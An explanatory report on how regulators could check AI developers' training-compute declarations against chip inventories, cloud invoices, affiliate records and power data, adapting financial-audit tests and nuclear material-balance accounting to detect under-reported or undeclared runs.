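# Checking AI compute declarations against chip inventories, cloud invoices and company accounts

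## What developers must declare about compute, and two ways a declaration can be wrong

Companies train large AI models on thousands of specialised chips that run for weeks or months. Governments have begun to use the amount of computing used in training as a rough guide to which models need closer supervision, because it tends to rise with a model's capabilities and developers can estimate it before the model exists. The rules rely on developers to report their own use through compute declarations, which state how much computing a developer used, for which training runs or purposes, over a given period.

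Suppose a developer tells a regulator that it carried out one training run of a certain size last year and no others. The regulator can test the stated size against other facts about the run, such as the number of chips, the days they ran and the size of the model. It is harder to check that there were no other runs, because the declaration contains no details of a run the developer left out. Financial auditors face the same difficulty when a company omits a debt from its accounts, and a regulator can borrow their methods by searching purchase records, equipment registers, cloud bills and contracts for computing missing from the declaration.

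### Units and the two formulas

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single piece of arithmetic such as a multiplication. Chip owners and cloud companies instead count GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one AI chip of any make, either available or running for one hour. The two meanings can give different totals. A company that rents 1,000 chips for a day has 24,000 GPU-hours available, but only 18,000 running if the chips stand idle for six hours.

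Converting chip time into FLOP also depends on utilisation, the share of a chip's peak speed that a workload achieves. The Nvidia H100 is a widely used AI chip, and other chips can be counted in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would do the same work. The older Nvidia A100 has a peak speed of roughly 300 trillion FLOP per second, against 989 trillion for the H100, so 1,000 A100s come to about 300 H100-equivalents if both types reach the same utilisation.

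The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out two ways to estimate a training run. The hardware formula is:

training compute = number of chips × running time in seconds × peak speed × utilisation

One of the Commission's worked examples is a language model that took 370,000 GPU-hours on H100s, or about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP at 50% utilisation. On the same assumptions, a run of 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in European law, needs about 5.6 million H100-hours.

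Utilisation is the main uncertainty in this formula. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service, puts it at 20% to 60% for language models, because chips spend time moving data through memory and waiting for earlier steps to finish. Across that range, the 10^25 run could need 4.7 million to 14 million H100-hours. The estimate also depends on which peak speed the developer uses. An H100 runs about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, and the Commission counts every operation equally whatever its precision, so a developer that quotes the 16-bit speed for an 8-bit run could halve its estimate.

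The other formula starts from the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and tokens are the word fragments it trains on. The six comes from the two passes the chips make for each token. The forward pass, which produces the model's prediction, takes about two operations per parameter, and the backward pass, which works out how to correct the parameters, takes about four. Some models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count. The approximation holds up well. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compare 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the short formula with 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation, a difference of about 6%.

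Erben and colleagues cite earlier work by Sevilla and colleagues, which found that the two formulas give estimates that differ by at most a factor of two, even when the estimator has to guess some inputs. Two of the earlier researchers, Jaime Sevilla and Lennart Heim, also co-wrote the JRC study. Across 23 pairs of estimates from the database of Epoch AI, a research institute, the average gap is about 1.4 times. These comparisons use models whose developers chose to publish the details, so the gaps reflect honest error. Even an honest error of a factor of two can put a model near a legal threshold on the wrong side of it.

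### Who must declare what

Of the laws in question, only the EU's AI Act requires developers to report a compute figure. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold, or of learning that the model will cross it. The Commission asks for the figure in FLOP to two significant figures, with a description of how the provider arrived at it, and accepts any method that in the provider's best judgement is accurate to within 30%. Article 53 and Annex XI also apply below the threshold. As Erben and colleagues explain, they require providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation of the computing they used, the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption, and to give it to the EU's AI Office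 on request. Some free and open-source models below the threshold are exempt.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In April 2026, the Commission's *General FAQ* still gave 10^25 FLOP as the threshold.

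The European Commission expects providers to estimate a model's training compute before the main training run starts, so an Article 52 notice is often a forecast. Auditors have to use the later documentation to check what actually happened. The duties fall on companies that place a model on the EU market, so a large run whose model never reaches that market may go undeclared without any breach.

New York and California use compute to decide which companies their laws cover, but require those companies to report other information. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Before releasing such a model, a developer must publish a transparency report that lists the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Developers with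 more than $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliates, must also add summaries of their risk assessments and file a disclosure statement on their owners, addresses and contacts. Neither document has to contain a compute figure, though the new state office that receives the disclosure statements may demand more information in them. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

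California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, follows the same pattern. *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a comparison by another law firm, Morrison Foerster, finds that the two laws mandate identical transparency reports, which would mean that California's report has no line for compute either. In both states, the developer calculates for itself whether it has passed the threshold, and a company that wrongly concludes it hasn't, or claims to have made that mistake, never files.

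There is disagreement about what developers should count. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes counting all the money and compute used to produce the finished system, because a narrow rule would encourage developers to move work outside the count. Its main example is distillation, in which a new model learns from the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. Casper and colleagues argue that the widely quoted $6 million budget for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 leaves out the cost of training its teacher, DeepSeek-R1. They would exempt open resources that a developer obtains for free and work that only reduces risks to society, but developers would have to justify each exemption in an itemised report that others can audit. The Commission's rules are narrower. Casper and colleagues credited its draft with counting teacher models,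 but the final guidelines of July 2025 leave out the training of those models.

| Activity | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning the released model | Counts | Count | Count, except work that only reduces risk |
| Experiments and discarded branches | Leaves out exploratory research | Leave out | Count discarded branches; basic research is a grey area |
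| Generating synthetic training data | Counts, including rejected samples, unless the data are public | Leave out if other models could reuse the data | Count |
| Training a teacher model | Leaves out | Leave out | Count |

A company can truthfully declare far fewer GPU-hours than it owns or rents if the rest went into experiments that the rules exempt. But a dishonest developer can leave out hours that belong to the declared run by telling an auditor that they were used for exempt experiments.

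### Under-reporting and non-declaration

In their chapter on verification, Erben and colleagues distinguish two kinds of non-compliance. A provider may declare a run but understate its compute, typically to stay below the threshold, or it may omit the run and so escape every duty attached to it. Auditors would call an omitted run a failure of completeness, as opposed to existence, which is whether the recorded items are real.

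Erben and colleagues propose that regulators guard against under-reporting by collecting estimates from both formulas and comparing them. If the two differ by more than a factor of ten, or conflict with other information from the provider, the regulator has evidence of non-compliance and can ask for the inputs behind each estimate. The Commission's guidelines let a provider choose one method, so the regulator would have to request the other estimate.

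A test that allows a tenfold gap between the two estimates is very loose. A developer that runs 20,000 H100s for 60 days at 40% utilisation uses about 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP, four times the European threshold. If it declares 14 days instead of 60, the hardware formula gives 9.6 × 10^24, just under the threshold. The model formula gives about the same figure if the developer also reduces the declared training data in proportion, say from 17 trillion tokens to 4 trillion for a model with 400 billion active parameters. Even if it forgot to change the token count, the two estimates would differ by a factor of only 4.3. A stricter limit would catch this, but it could not go much below twofold without flagging honest developers, and no limit would catch a developer that scales both sets of inputs together.

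Erben and colleagues acknowledge that comparing a provider's own figures does not detect fraudulent reporting, since direct verification would require the regulator or a trusted third party to have access to the hardware. They suggest also estimating compute from energy consumption. This helps if the numbers come from a power company's meter, but the sources they name are the Annex XI documentation and corporate environmental reports, both of which the developer writes.

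Erben and colleagues' other check uses the model itself. More training compute generally brings better performance, so a model that performs unusually well for its declared compute deserves a closer look. This evidence does not come from the developer's paperwork, but it is weak because better algorithms and data also raise performance, and they stress that developers need less compute each year to reach a given level. A regulator also cannot test a model from a hidden run if the developer keeps it in-house.

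Data from cloud companies would be better evidence of a run's size, because the developer does not write it. Erben and colleagues note that cloud companies already collect much of this data for billing and performance monitoring. One customer's data sets an upper bound on the size of its training run, but a developer can make the size harder to determine by splitting the work among several providers.

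Comparing the formulas cannot reveal a run that the developer never declared. If the developer in the example reports its 60-day run accurately but omits another, the two formulas will agree on the declared run just as closely. To address undeclared runs, Erben and colleagues start from capacity. They propose requiring cloud companies to identify customers with access to very large amounts of compute, keeping a map of large clusters and their owners, and protecting employees who report violations. Few companies have clusters big enough for a run above the threshold, so the list of candidates is short. But being on the list proves nothing about what a company's chips did, and they can cross the threshold in a small fraction of their time. xAI had 100,000 H100s in one cluster by July 2024. At half of peak speed, those chips perform 10^25 FLOP in about 56 hours, less than 1% of a year, so a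 regulator would have to account for nearly all of the cluster's time to rule out a hidden run of that size.

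## How financial auditors look for items missing from the books

Auditors of companies listed in the United States follow the rules of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Its standard on audit evidence, *AS 1105*, lists five kinds of claim that a company makes about its published accounts. The two that matter most for compute declarations are existence (what the accounts record is real) and completeness (nothing is missing from them). A test that works well for one can be useless for the other.

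Auditors in most other countries follow the International Standards on Auditing (ISA), which cover the same topics under different numbers. ISA 505 deals with confirmation by outside parties, ISA 501 with stock counts, ISA 520 with analytical procedures and ISA 550 with related parties.

### The direction of a test

To find items missing from a company's ledger, auditors pick documents from outside it, such as invoices, and look for the matching entries. They call this tracing. The reverse procedure, vouching, starts with ledger entries and looks for the invoice or contract behind each one. Vouching catches invented entries, because the company has no genuine document to support them. It can't catch an invoice that nobody recorded, because the auditor only looks for documents that the ledger leads to.

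Under the PCAOB's sampling standard, *AS 2315*, auditors looking for missing items have to draw their sample from a source that would include them. Its examples include payments after the year's end, which can reveal purchases the company never recorded, and shipping documents, which can reveal unrecorded sales. A bigger sample from the wrong source doesn't help. An auditor could write to every customer who owes money according to the ledger, receive a perfect set of replies, and learn nothing about customers the ledger leaves out. The PCAOB uses this example in a paragraph that it has amended with effect from 15 December 2026.

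Checking a developer's declared runs against their chip counts, running times and token counts is vouching, however carefully the regulator does it.

Companies usually want to look richer than they are, so auditors worry most about invented assets and missing debts. A compute declaration is more like a list of debts, since each extra run can bring duties, so a regulator should mostly trace, checking that runs found in chip and cloud records appear in the declaration. But a developer that hides a run still has to explain what its chips were doing, and it can do that by exaggerating its idle time, its exempt experiments or the hours of a run it has already declared. Suppose the declared run took 50 million H100-hours and the hidden one took 5.6 million, enough for 10^25 FLOP at 50% utilisation. Adding the hidden hours to the declared run raises its figure by 11%, well within the 30% margin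 that the European Commission accepts, and brings no new duties because the run was already over the threshold. To catch this, the regulator has to vouch, asking for evidence that the declared run used all of its hours.

### The search for unrecorded liabilities

Auditors have a routine for finding debts that a company has left out of its accounts. The routine is mostly customary, and the PCAOB's standards cover only parts of it. It works because suppliers expect payment. A company can keep a bill out of its December ledger, but unless the supplier helps hide it, the company will probably have to pay within weeks, and its bank will record the payment.

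Auditors look for unrecorded debts by checking payments made after the year's end. The auditor gets the bank statements for the following weeks or months, takes every payment above a set size and finds the invoice behind it. If the supplier delivered before the year's end, the debt belonged in the old year's accounts, whatever the date on the invoice, and the auditor checks whether it is there. For example, a developer might pay a cloud company $9 million in February on an invoice for 3 million H100-hours in November. At 50% utilisation that is about 5.3 × 10^24 FLOP, more than half of the European threshold, and the regulator can ask which declared run the hours belong to.

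A company can owe money for goods before it receives an invoice. To find such debts, auditors use the receiving reports that warehouse staff write when goods arrive. They compare the last reports before the year's end with the invoices and the company's list of unbilled deliveries. A delivery that appears in neither has been left out of the books. The company writes these reports itself, but the people who unload lorries rarely keep the ledger, so hiding a delivery usually requires warehouse and accounting staff to cooperate.

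**Open purchase orders** are orders that the supplier hasn't finished filling. If a company ordered servers in March for delivery in September and the order is still open in January, either the supplier is late or the servers arrived and nobody recorded them. AI chip deliveries will often be late, so the auditor needs to ask the supplier whether it has delivered the servers.

Many suppliers send each customer a regular statement that lists every invoice and payment. The auditor compares it with the supplier's account in the company's ledger and accounts for every difference. An invoice that appears only on the statement may be in the post or in dispute, or the company may have left it out of the ledger. A statement is better evidence than a stack of invoices because a company can simply remove an invoice from the stack, but would have to forge the statement to remove a line from it.

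To find debts missing from the books, auditors write to the suppliers that did the most business with the company that year or in earlier years, even if the ledger shows no debt to them. They don't concentrate on the largest balances, as they do when testing assets, because a supplier whose bills the company has hidden will show a small balance or none. Writing to known suppliers still misses any that never appeared in the company's records. An ordinary company could have thousands of possible suppliers, too many to write to. Few companies can supply AI chips by the thousand, so a regulator could write to nearly all of them, which makes the test more powerful for compute than for ordinary debts.

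In a cut-off test, the auditor takes the last deliveries before the year's end and the first ones after it, and checks that the company recorded each in the right year. *AS 2401*, the PCAOB's standard on fraud, lists being on site at the period's end to watch the goods leave as one possible response to a risk of fraud. Similarly, a 40-day training run from 12 December to 20 January could be missing from both years' compute declarations if the developer counts runs by end date in the first declaration and by start date in the second.

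A regulator has to extend this routine considerably, reading payments made during the whole declaration period as well as those made after it, and also earlier payments for chips and prepaid cloud time still in use during the period. Auditors concentrate on the weeks after year end because accounts show what a company owes on a single day, and bills it has already paid are no longer debts. A compute declaration covers a whole period, so a developer could pay for an undeclared cluster in June and record the payment correctly, and its auditor would have no reason to object.

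### Asking outside parties

In a third-party confirmation, an outside party tells the auditor directly about a balance or contract. The PCAOB's *AS 2310* governs these confirmations for fiscal years ending on or after 15 June 2025. It replaced a standard that was more than 30 years old and had hardly changed as companies moved to electronic communication.

The auditor chooses the items, sends the requests and receives the replies, so that neither passes through the company. If a supplier sends its reply to the company by mistake, the auditor has to ask for it again, and a reply by telephone does not count. The PCAOB lists signs that someone has intercepted a request, such as a reply from a different address or one without a signature. Auditors can use an electronic service to send and receive these messages, but not if the company could override the service's controls.

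The wording of the request also matters. Some requests state a balance and ask the supplier whether it agrees. Others leave the figure blank, which can give more reliable evidence because the supplier has to look it up, though fewer suppliers may reply. A negative request asks for a reply only if the supplier disagrees. Silence could then mean that the supplier agrees or that nobody opened the letter, so the PCAOB doesn't accept negative requests as sufficient evidence on their own. A regulator that asks cloud companies to get in touch only if they have an undeclared customer would have the same problem. It would do better to require a written answer from every company, including those with nothing to report.

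Auditors must normally get outside evidence for cash and for money that customers owe, which companies tend to exaggerate. Confirming debts is optional, even though the PCAOB says a well-designed confirmation can help show that debt and unpaid bills are fully recorded. A compute audit would need the opposite emphasis, with compulsory confirmation from suppliers.

Two other auditing rules carry over well to compute. An auditor may look directly at a bank's records, for instance on its secure website, instead of writing to the bank. The equivalent for compute is access to a cloud company's billing system. Auditors should also consider asking a bank about its other dealings with the company, such as loans and guarantees, and about any side agreements they suspect. A regulator could likewise ask a cloud company about every account the developer controls, not only the one on the invoice, and about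 any credits or free capacity.

If a supplier doesn't answer, the auditor follows up and then turns to other evidence, such as later payments and the supplier's correspondence. The auditor can skip that work only if the accounts would still be acceptable even if every unanswered item were entirely wrong. Auditors must also consider whether a respondent has a reason to mislead them. This is a concern for AI because some large cloud companies own shares in the developers they supply.

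### Counting the chips

The PCAOB's *AS 2510* requires auditors to make or observe at least some physical counts of goods that a company holds for sale. Tests of the accounting records alone are never enough to establish quantities. The PCAOB says these rules are among its oldest and is considering revisions. They don't apply directly to an AI developer's chips, which are equipment and not goods for sale, but physical counts work for both.

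ISA 501 suggests that auditors test an inventory count in both directions, by tracing items from the count sheets to the shelves and from the shelves to the count sheets. Only the second test can show that an item on the shelves is missing from the sheets. In a data centre, the auditor would choose racks at random, read the serial numbers and look for them in the developer's equipment register.

Where there is a risk of fraud, the PCAOB suggests that auditors arrive unannounced, count every site on the same date and open boxes to check their contents. These precautions mainly stop a company from counting the same goods twice, but they also make it harder for a developer to hide chips. If an auditor visits two sites a month apart, the developer could move servers out of each one before its visit, but not if the auditor counts both on the same day. The PCAOB also suggests sorting items by serial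 number to find omissions and duplicates. An AI developer's serial numbers may not run in sequence, so a regulator would do better to compare them with the chip seller's shipping list.

If someone else holds the goods, the auditor ordinarily gets written confirmation from the custodian, and for large holdings adds further checks, such as a count or an independent report on the custodian's controls. Servers that a developer keeps in a landlord's data centre are in much the same position. The PCAOB notes that observation in general covers only the moment at which it takes place, and that people may behave differently when an auditor is watching. Even a perfect count has these limits, and it can't show what the chips were computing last month.

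### Comparing the figures with an independent estimate

In an analytical procedure, the auditor estimates what a figure should be and investigates if the company's figure is too far from the estimate. The PCAOB's *AS 2305* allows estimates from non-financial data. An auditor might estimate a shop's sales from its floor space, or compare the wage bill with the number of staff to look for unauthorised payments. These tests help check completeness because they can suggest that something is missing even when the auditor has no document showing that the company should have recorded it.

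What auditors can find depends largely on how detailed the figures are. The PCAOB tells auditors that monthly figures usually work better than annual ones, and figures for each site better than figures for the whole company. For example, if a site has 20,000 H100s and each running chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, the site uses about 245 gigawatt-hours in a year of constant running. A hidden run of 5.6 million H100-hours adds at most 8 gigawatt-hours, or 3%, which an auditor couldn't distinguish from extra cooling in a hot summer. But the site could complete that run in less than 12 days. If the developer claims that the chips were idle on those days, daily meter readings would show the site drawing full power when it should have been drawing much less.

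The auditor should decide in advance how large a difference to accept between the estimate and the company's figure, and has to investigate anything bigger. The auditor ordinarily needs other evidence to support management's explanation of the difference. A poor estimate can also match the company's figure for the wrong reason. A June 2024 proposal on the PCAOB's *Substantive Analytical Procedures* project page would stop auditors from building an estimate out of the company's own figure, a practice auditors call circular auditing. The older text was still in force in August 2026.

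The PCAOB considers analytical procedures poorly suited to detecting fraud on their own, because managers can adjust the records so that the expected relationships hold. Even with readings from a power company's meter, an auditor can't tell a hidden run from a declared one, and the readings would also be consistent with a developer's claim that its chips were busy with exempt experiments.

### Finding affiliates that the company didn't mention

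A developer may borrow chips for free from an affiliate, a company tied to it by ownership or control. There may then be no invoice or payment for the auditor to find, whether or not the two companies combine their accounts. Auditors look for these arrangements when they examine related parties, which also include major shareholders and senior managers.

The PCAOB's *AS 2410* requires the auditor to ask managers for the names of the company's related parties and then test whether their list is complete. The auditor must read the minutes of board and shareholder meetings, and can also look at tax filings, shareholder registers and organisation charts. Warning signs include free use of premises or other assets, non-cash exchanges that make no commercial sense, and deals in which two companies pay each other similar amounts. If the auditor sees signs of a related party that managers didn't mention,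 the auditor must do more than ask them about it. If it does exist, the auditor must consider why they left it out and whether there are others.

A regulator could follow almost the same steps. It would ask each affiliate about its chips and cloud contracts, including affiliates with no obvious connection to AI.

### How large an omission matters

Auditors set a materiality level, the amount above which an error would matter to people who use the accounts, and don't try to find every error below it. The PCAOB's *AS 2105* uses the US Supreme Court's definition, under which a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably have seen it as significantly changing the overall picture. Auditors often set the level at about 5% of pre-tax profit, or 0.5% to 1% of revenue if the company makes little profit.

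These levels are far too high for detecting a training run left out of the books. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, 0.5% is $100 million. If renting an H100 costs $3 an hour, a run of 5.6 million H100-hours costs about $17 million. The company could omit five such runs and stay below its auditor's limit. A clean audit report is therefore very weak evidence that a developer's compute declaration is complete.

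Setting the limit for unexplained compute as a percentage of the developer's total wouldn't work either. A cluster of 100,000 H100s has 876 million GPU-hours available in a year, and 5% of that is enough for nearly eight runs of 10^25 FLOP. A regulator has to set a fixed number of GPU-hours based on the legal threshold. It then needs smaller limits for each site and supplier, because gaps that look harmless individually could add up to a run. The PCAOB likewise requires auditors to set lower limits for individual accounts and locations than for the company as a whole. Auditors also use lower limits for sensitive items, such as deals that involve a conflict of interest.

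Sampling is sensible for small errors scattered through the books. If an auditor finds $3,000 of errors in a sample of 50 entries out of 1,000, the PCAOB lets the auditor estimate $60,000 of errors in total. But a developer could put a whole hidden run under a single contract, and if it has 40 contracts, a random sample of ten would miss that one three times out of four. Auditors are supposed to examine every item that could exceed the limit by itself, which for a large developer probably means every substantial cloud contract.

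An auditor has to consider whether the conclusion would change if all the undocumented items were wrong. Similarly, if a developer has no logs for a cluster for three weeks, a regulator would have to work out whether a run above the threshold could fit into those weeks and, if so, look for other evidence.

### The tests in compute form

The table adapts each test so that a regulator could apply it to a compute declaration. Reserved capacity means chips that a cloud company holds for one customer for a fixed term. Barter means getting compute in exchange for something other than cash, such as shares or services.

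| Test in a financial audit | Version for a compute declaration | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Payments after the year's end | Read payments to chip sellers, cloud companies, data-centre landlords and power companies, both during the declared period and for several months after it. Match each one to declared or idle GPU-hours | Compute that an affiliate paid for or that the developer got by barter |
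| Goods received without an invoice | Compare delivery and installation records at each data centre with the developer's chip register. Ask cloud companies for hours they have supplied but not yet billed | Deliveries to a site that the regulator doesn't know about |
| Open purchase orders | List unfilled chip orders and current reserved-capacity contracts, and ask each seller how much it has delivered | Orders in another company's name |
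| Supplier statements | Get a statement for the full period from each cloud company and explain every difference from the declared hours | A second account under a different name |
| Requests to suppliers with no balance | Ask every large cloud provider and chip seller whether the developer is a customer, including those the developer didn't name | Resellers, and small or foreign providers |
| Cut-off tests | List the jobs running on the first and last days of the period, and check that each appears in one declaration or the next | Jobs that the developer deleted from its logs |
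| Blank-form confirmation | Have each provider fill in the chip types, dates and GPU-hours for all of the developer's accounts, and reply straight to the regulator | False answers from a provider that wants to protect the developer |
| Stock count | Count chips at all known sites on one day without notice, and compare serial numbers with the sellers' shipping lists | Undisclosed sites, and what the chips were computing |
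| Analytical procedures | Estimate GPU-hours from daily electricity readings and compare them with the hours declared as running and idle | A hidden run that the developer describes as exempt work |
| Related-party work | Compile a list of affiliates from registers, filings and board minutes, then ask each one about chips and cloud contracts | Informal arrangements between companies with no ownership tie |
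| Materiality | Set the largest acceptable gap in GPU-hours, well below the size of a run at the legal threshold | Small gaps that add up, if the regulator judges each one separately |

The right-hand column is more about names and places than quantities. Most of these tests assume the regulator knows which companies and sites to examine. The requests to suppliers and the search for affiliates are the main exceptions, so a regulator with little time should probably start with those.

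### Reasonable assurance

The PCAOB's *AS 1000* requires auditors to obtain reasonable assurance, which is high but not absolute, that the accounts contain no material misstatement. An auditor who can't get enough evidence must decline to give an opinion or withdraw from the work. A regulator can't withdraw from supervising a developer, so its rules would have to specify in advance what happens when the records are too poor to test.

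Fraud is harder to find than error, and the PCAOB warns that tests that find errors may miss fraud. Auditors rarely authenticate documents and are not specially trained to do so. A newer rule in the PCAOB's evidence standard narrows this gap slightly. If a company provides electronic documents that it received from outside sources, such as a supplier's invoice, the auditor must understand how the company obtained and stored them, then test either whether the company changed them or the controls that should prevent changes. The rule applies to fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025 (PCAOB, 2025).

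Collusion can defeat even a careful auditor. Several employees can give the same false explanation, and an outside party can send a false confirmation. Confirmations can also be forged. Auditors of the Italian dairy company Parmalat accepted a forged letter about a bank account. A regulator should therefore expect these tests to be less reliable at finding a training run that a developer has deliberately hidden than one left out by mistake.

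An AI computing run is harder to hide when more people would have to lie about it. A developer that hides a run on its own chips may need false records from the chip seller, the landlord and the power company, and silence from its own staff. If it rents from a single cloud company that also owns part of the developer, one false confirmation could hide the whole run.

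## Balancing the GPU-hours available against the GPU-hours declared

The audit tests look for missing items one document or one site at a time, but a regulator can also check the total. The regulator works out how many GPU-hours the developer's chips could have supplied during the year, subtracts the declared hours and the idle hours, and asks the developer to explain the rest.

Ansari (2026) finds in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that none of the EU, the United States and the UK has set up an independent technical way to test the figures developers report. Cloud billing records are the most readily available evidence, but each provider's records cover only its own customers and omit the chips that developers own. A balance combines the records of different providers with counts of those chips.

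### Counting chips, then hours

The first step counts chips:

chips held = opening chips + bought + rented in − sold − retired − rented out

The second step turns chips into hours:

unexplained balance = (chips held × hours in the period) − declared GPU-hours − idle GPU-hours

The GPU-hours available are the number of chips a company holds multiplied by the hours it holds them. The declared GPU-hours count only the hours the chips were running. The example below uses a hypothetical company, counts every chip in H100-equivalents, and assumes that all purchases, sales and rentals take effect on 1 January.

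| Line | Amount |
|---|---|
| Opening chips | 90,000 |
| Plus bought | 12,000 |
| Plus rented in | 8,000 |
| Minus sold | 3,000 |
| Minus retired | 2,000 |
| Minus rented out | 5,000 |
| **Chips held** | **100,000** |
| GPU-hours available (× 8,760 hours) | 876 million |
| Minus declared use | 780 million |
| Minus idle time | 70 million |
| **Unexplained balance** | **26 million (3%)** |

The 26 million hours may have an innocent explanation. If the 12,000 new chips arrived on 1 April, the developer could not use them for the first 90 days of the year, which accounts for 25.9 million of those GPU-hours. But a dishonest developer could produce the same figures by taking delivery in January, recording the chips in April and running them undeclared for the three months in between. An inspector who counted chips on 31 December would still find the right number. A regulator therefore needs the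 date of each change in the chip inventory as well as its size, preferably from the seller.

Converting between chip types can also create a gap. Suppose the developer owns 50,000 older chips and counts each as 0.30 of an H100, while the regulator uses 0.32. They agree on the number of chips, but their totals differ by 8.8 million GPU-hours a year. It is safer to keep a separate balance for each chip type and convert only the remainder of each.

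The declared hours have to cover everything the chips did. In the example, the 780 million GPU-hours might include 300 million for training, 350 million for answering users' requests and 130 million for experiments. The EU's declarations concern the training of particular models, so a regulator with only those declarations would find hundreds of millions of hours unexplained even if the company were honest.

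The balance can also be negative, when a developer declares more hours than its chips could have supplied. The developer may have exaggerated its use or left chips out of the count. The regulator should follow up a negative balance as seriously as a positive one.

If a developer leaves out both a cluster's chips and the work done on them, both sides of the balance fall by the same amount, so the omission doesn't show. The regulator can use the balance to test only the chips it knows about, and has to look for others through sellers, landlords and affiliates.

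### What the unexplained hours could hide

At a rounded peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second for an H100 and 40% utilisation, a run of 10^25 FLOP, the European threshold, needs about 6.9 million GPU-hours. (The earlier figure of 5.6 million assumes 50% utilisation.) The 26 million unexplained hours could hold three such runs and most of a fourth. A run of 10^26 FLOP, the New York threshold, needs about 69 million GPU-hours, or 8% of the total, and wouldn't fit in the unexplained hours.

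The regulator has to guess the utilisation of a hidden run, which only the developer knows. At 60%, the 10^25 FLOP run needs only 4.6 million hours, and five such runs would fit into the gap. The regulator should assume a high figure, because a run needs fewer hours at higher utilisation. Even at 90%, a run of 10^26 FLOP needs 31 million hours, so in this example the regulator could still rule it out if the declared and idle hours are accurate.

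The same arithmetic links the error in the balance to the size of run that it could conceal:

hidden FLOP = error rate × chips held × seconds in the period × peak speed × utilisation

The next table applies it to a full year at 40% utilisation. The figures in brackets are the number of 10^25 runs that would fit within the error.

| H100-equivalents held | GPU-hours available | 1% error | 5% error | 10% error | Error equal to one run |
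|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 87.6 million | 0.9 million (0.1) | 4.4 million (0.6) | 8.8 million (1.3) | 7.9% |
| 100,000 | 876 million | 8.8 million (1.3) | 43.8 million (6.3) | 87.6 million (13) | 0.79% |
| 1,000,000 | 8.76 billion | 87.6 million (13) | 438 million (63) | 876 million (126) | 0.079% |

The error in GPU-hours grows with the fleet, but the legal threshold is fixed, so each time a developer doubles its chips, the regulator has to halve the error rate to detect the same run. Ansari cites an estimate that the training compute of leading models has doubled about every six months. If fleets grew nearly that fast, a regulator would soon need more precision than any company's records are likely to support. Raising the threshold to 10^26, as Erben and colleagues recommend, would make every tolerance in the last column ten times larger, but would exempt all runs below it.

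Balancing over shorter periods makes an undeclared run easier to detect, as it does in analytical procedures. A fleet of 100,000 chips has about 73 million GPU-hours available in a month, and a run of 6.9 million GPU-hours would use more than 9% of them. A regulator whose monthly balance is accurate to 5% would notice if the developer did the whole run in one month. The developer could instead spread the run over a year on about 800 chips, using only 0.8% of each month's GPU-hours, but it would then have to wait a year for its model.

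### Material unaccounted for at nuclear plants

Nuclear inspectors have faced this problem for decades. Operators of plants that handle plutonium periodically measure their stock and compare the result with their books. Inspectors call the difference "material unaccounted for". A British minister told Parliament that a negative figure is an apparent loss and a positive one an apparent gain, and that these differences come mainly from uncertainty in the measurements (Hansard, 2004).

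The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear plants around the world, has a fixed amount that it wants to be able to detect. For plutonium this "significant quantity" is 8 kg, roughly enough for one weapon, and like a training threshold it is the same for a small plant and a large one. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, revisits a 1990 calculation by Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for Rokkasho, a very large Japanese plant that extracts plutonium from spent fuel. Miller used this formula:

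smallest loss that inspectors can expect to detect = 3.29 × measurement uncertainty × amount processed between stocktakes

The 3.29 is the sum of two margins of 1.645 standard deviations. Inspectors set the alarm 1.645 standard deviations above zero, so that measurement error alone triggers it only 5% of the time. A real loss must then be another 1.645 standard deviations larger to trigger it 95% of the time. With an uncertainty of 1% and one stocktake a year, the smallest loss that met both requirements at Rokkasho was 246 kg, or more than 30 significant quantities. The IAEA once used a goal based on this formula and seems to have dropped it by 1991. Lyman suggests that dropping it could be seen as a way to hide embarrassing results.

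To apply Miller's formula to the illustrative AI company, suppose the uncertainty in its balance is 1% of the hours available, or 8.8 million GPU-hours, and errors follow a bell curve. The regulator sets its alarm at 14.4 million hours, so the unexplained 26 million would trigger an investigation. A single hidden run of 6.9 million hours would trigger the alarm only about one time in five. If the regulator lowered the alarm until it caught such a run 95% of the time, a company with nothing to hide would trigger it about four years in five. To meet both of the IAEA's requirements, the regulator would have to cut the uncertainty to about 0.24% of the hours available.

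Sellafield, in north-west England, is the site of the UK's main plutonium plants. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Inventory differences at UK civil nuclear sites in 2016/17* reports an apparent loss there of 38.2 kg of plutonium, nearly five significant quantities. The regulator attributes such differences mainly to measurement uncertainty and sees no evidence of a leak, diversion or theft. The 2022/23 edition reports an apparent loss of 25.2 kg. edie, an environmental news site, put an earlier Sellafield difference at about 0.5% of the material processed, half of what the IAEA's standards allow. A large plant can stay within a percentage limit while being unable to account for several weapons' worth of plutonium, just as an AI company can explain 97% of its GPU-hours and still have enough unexplained hours for three training runs.

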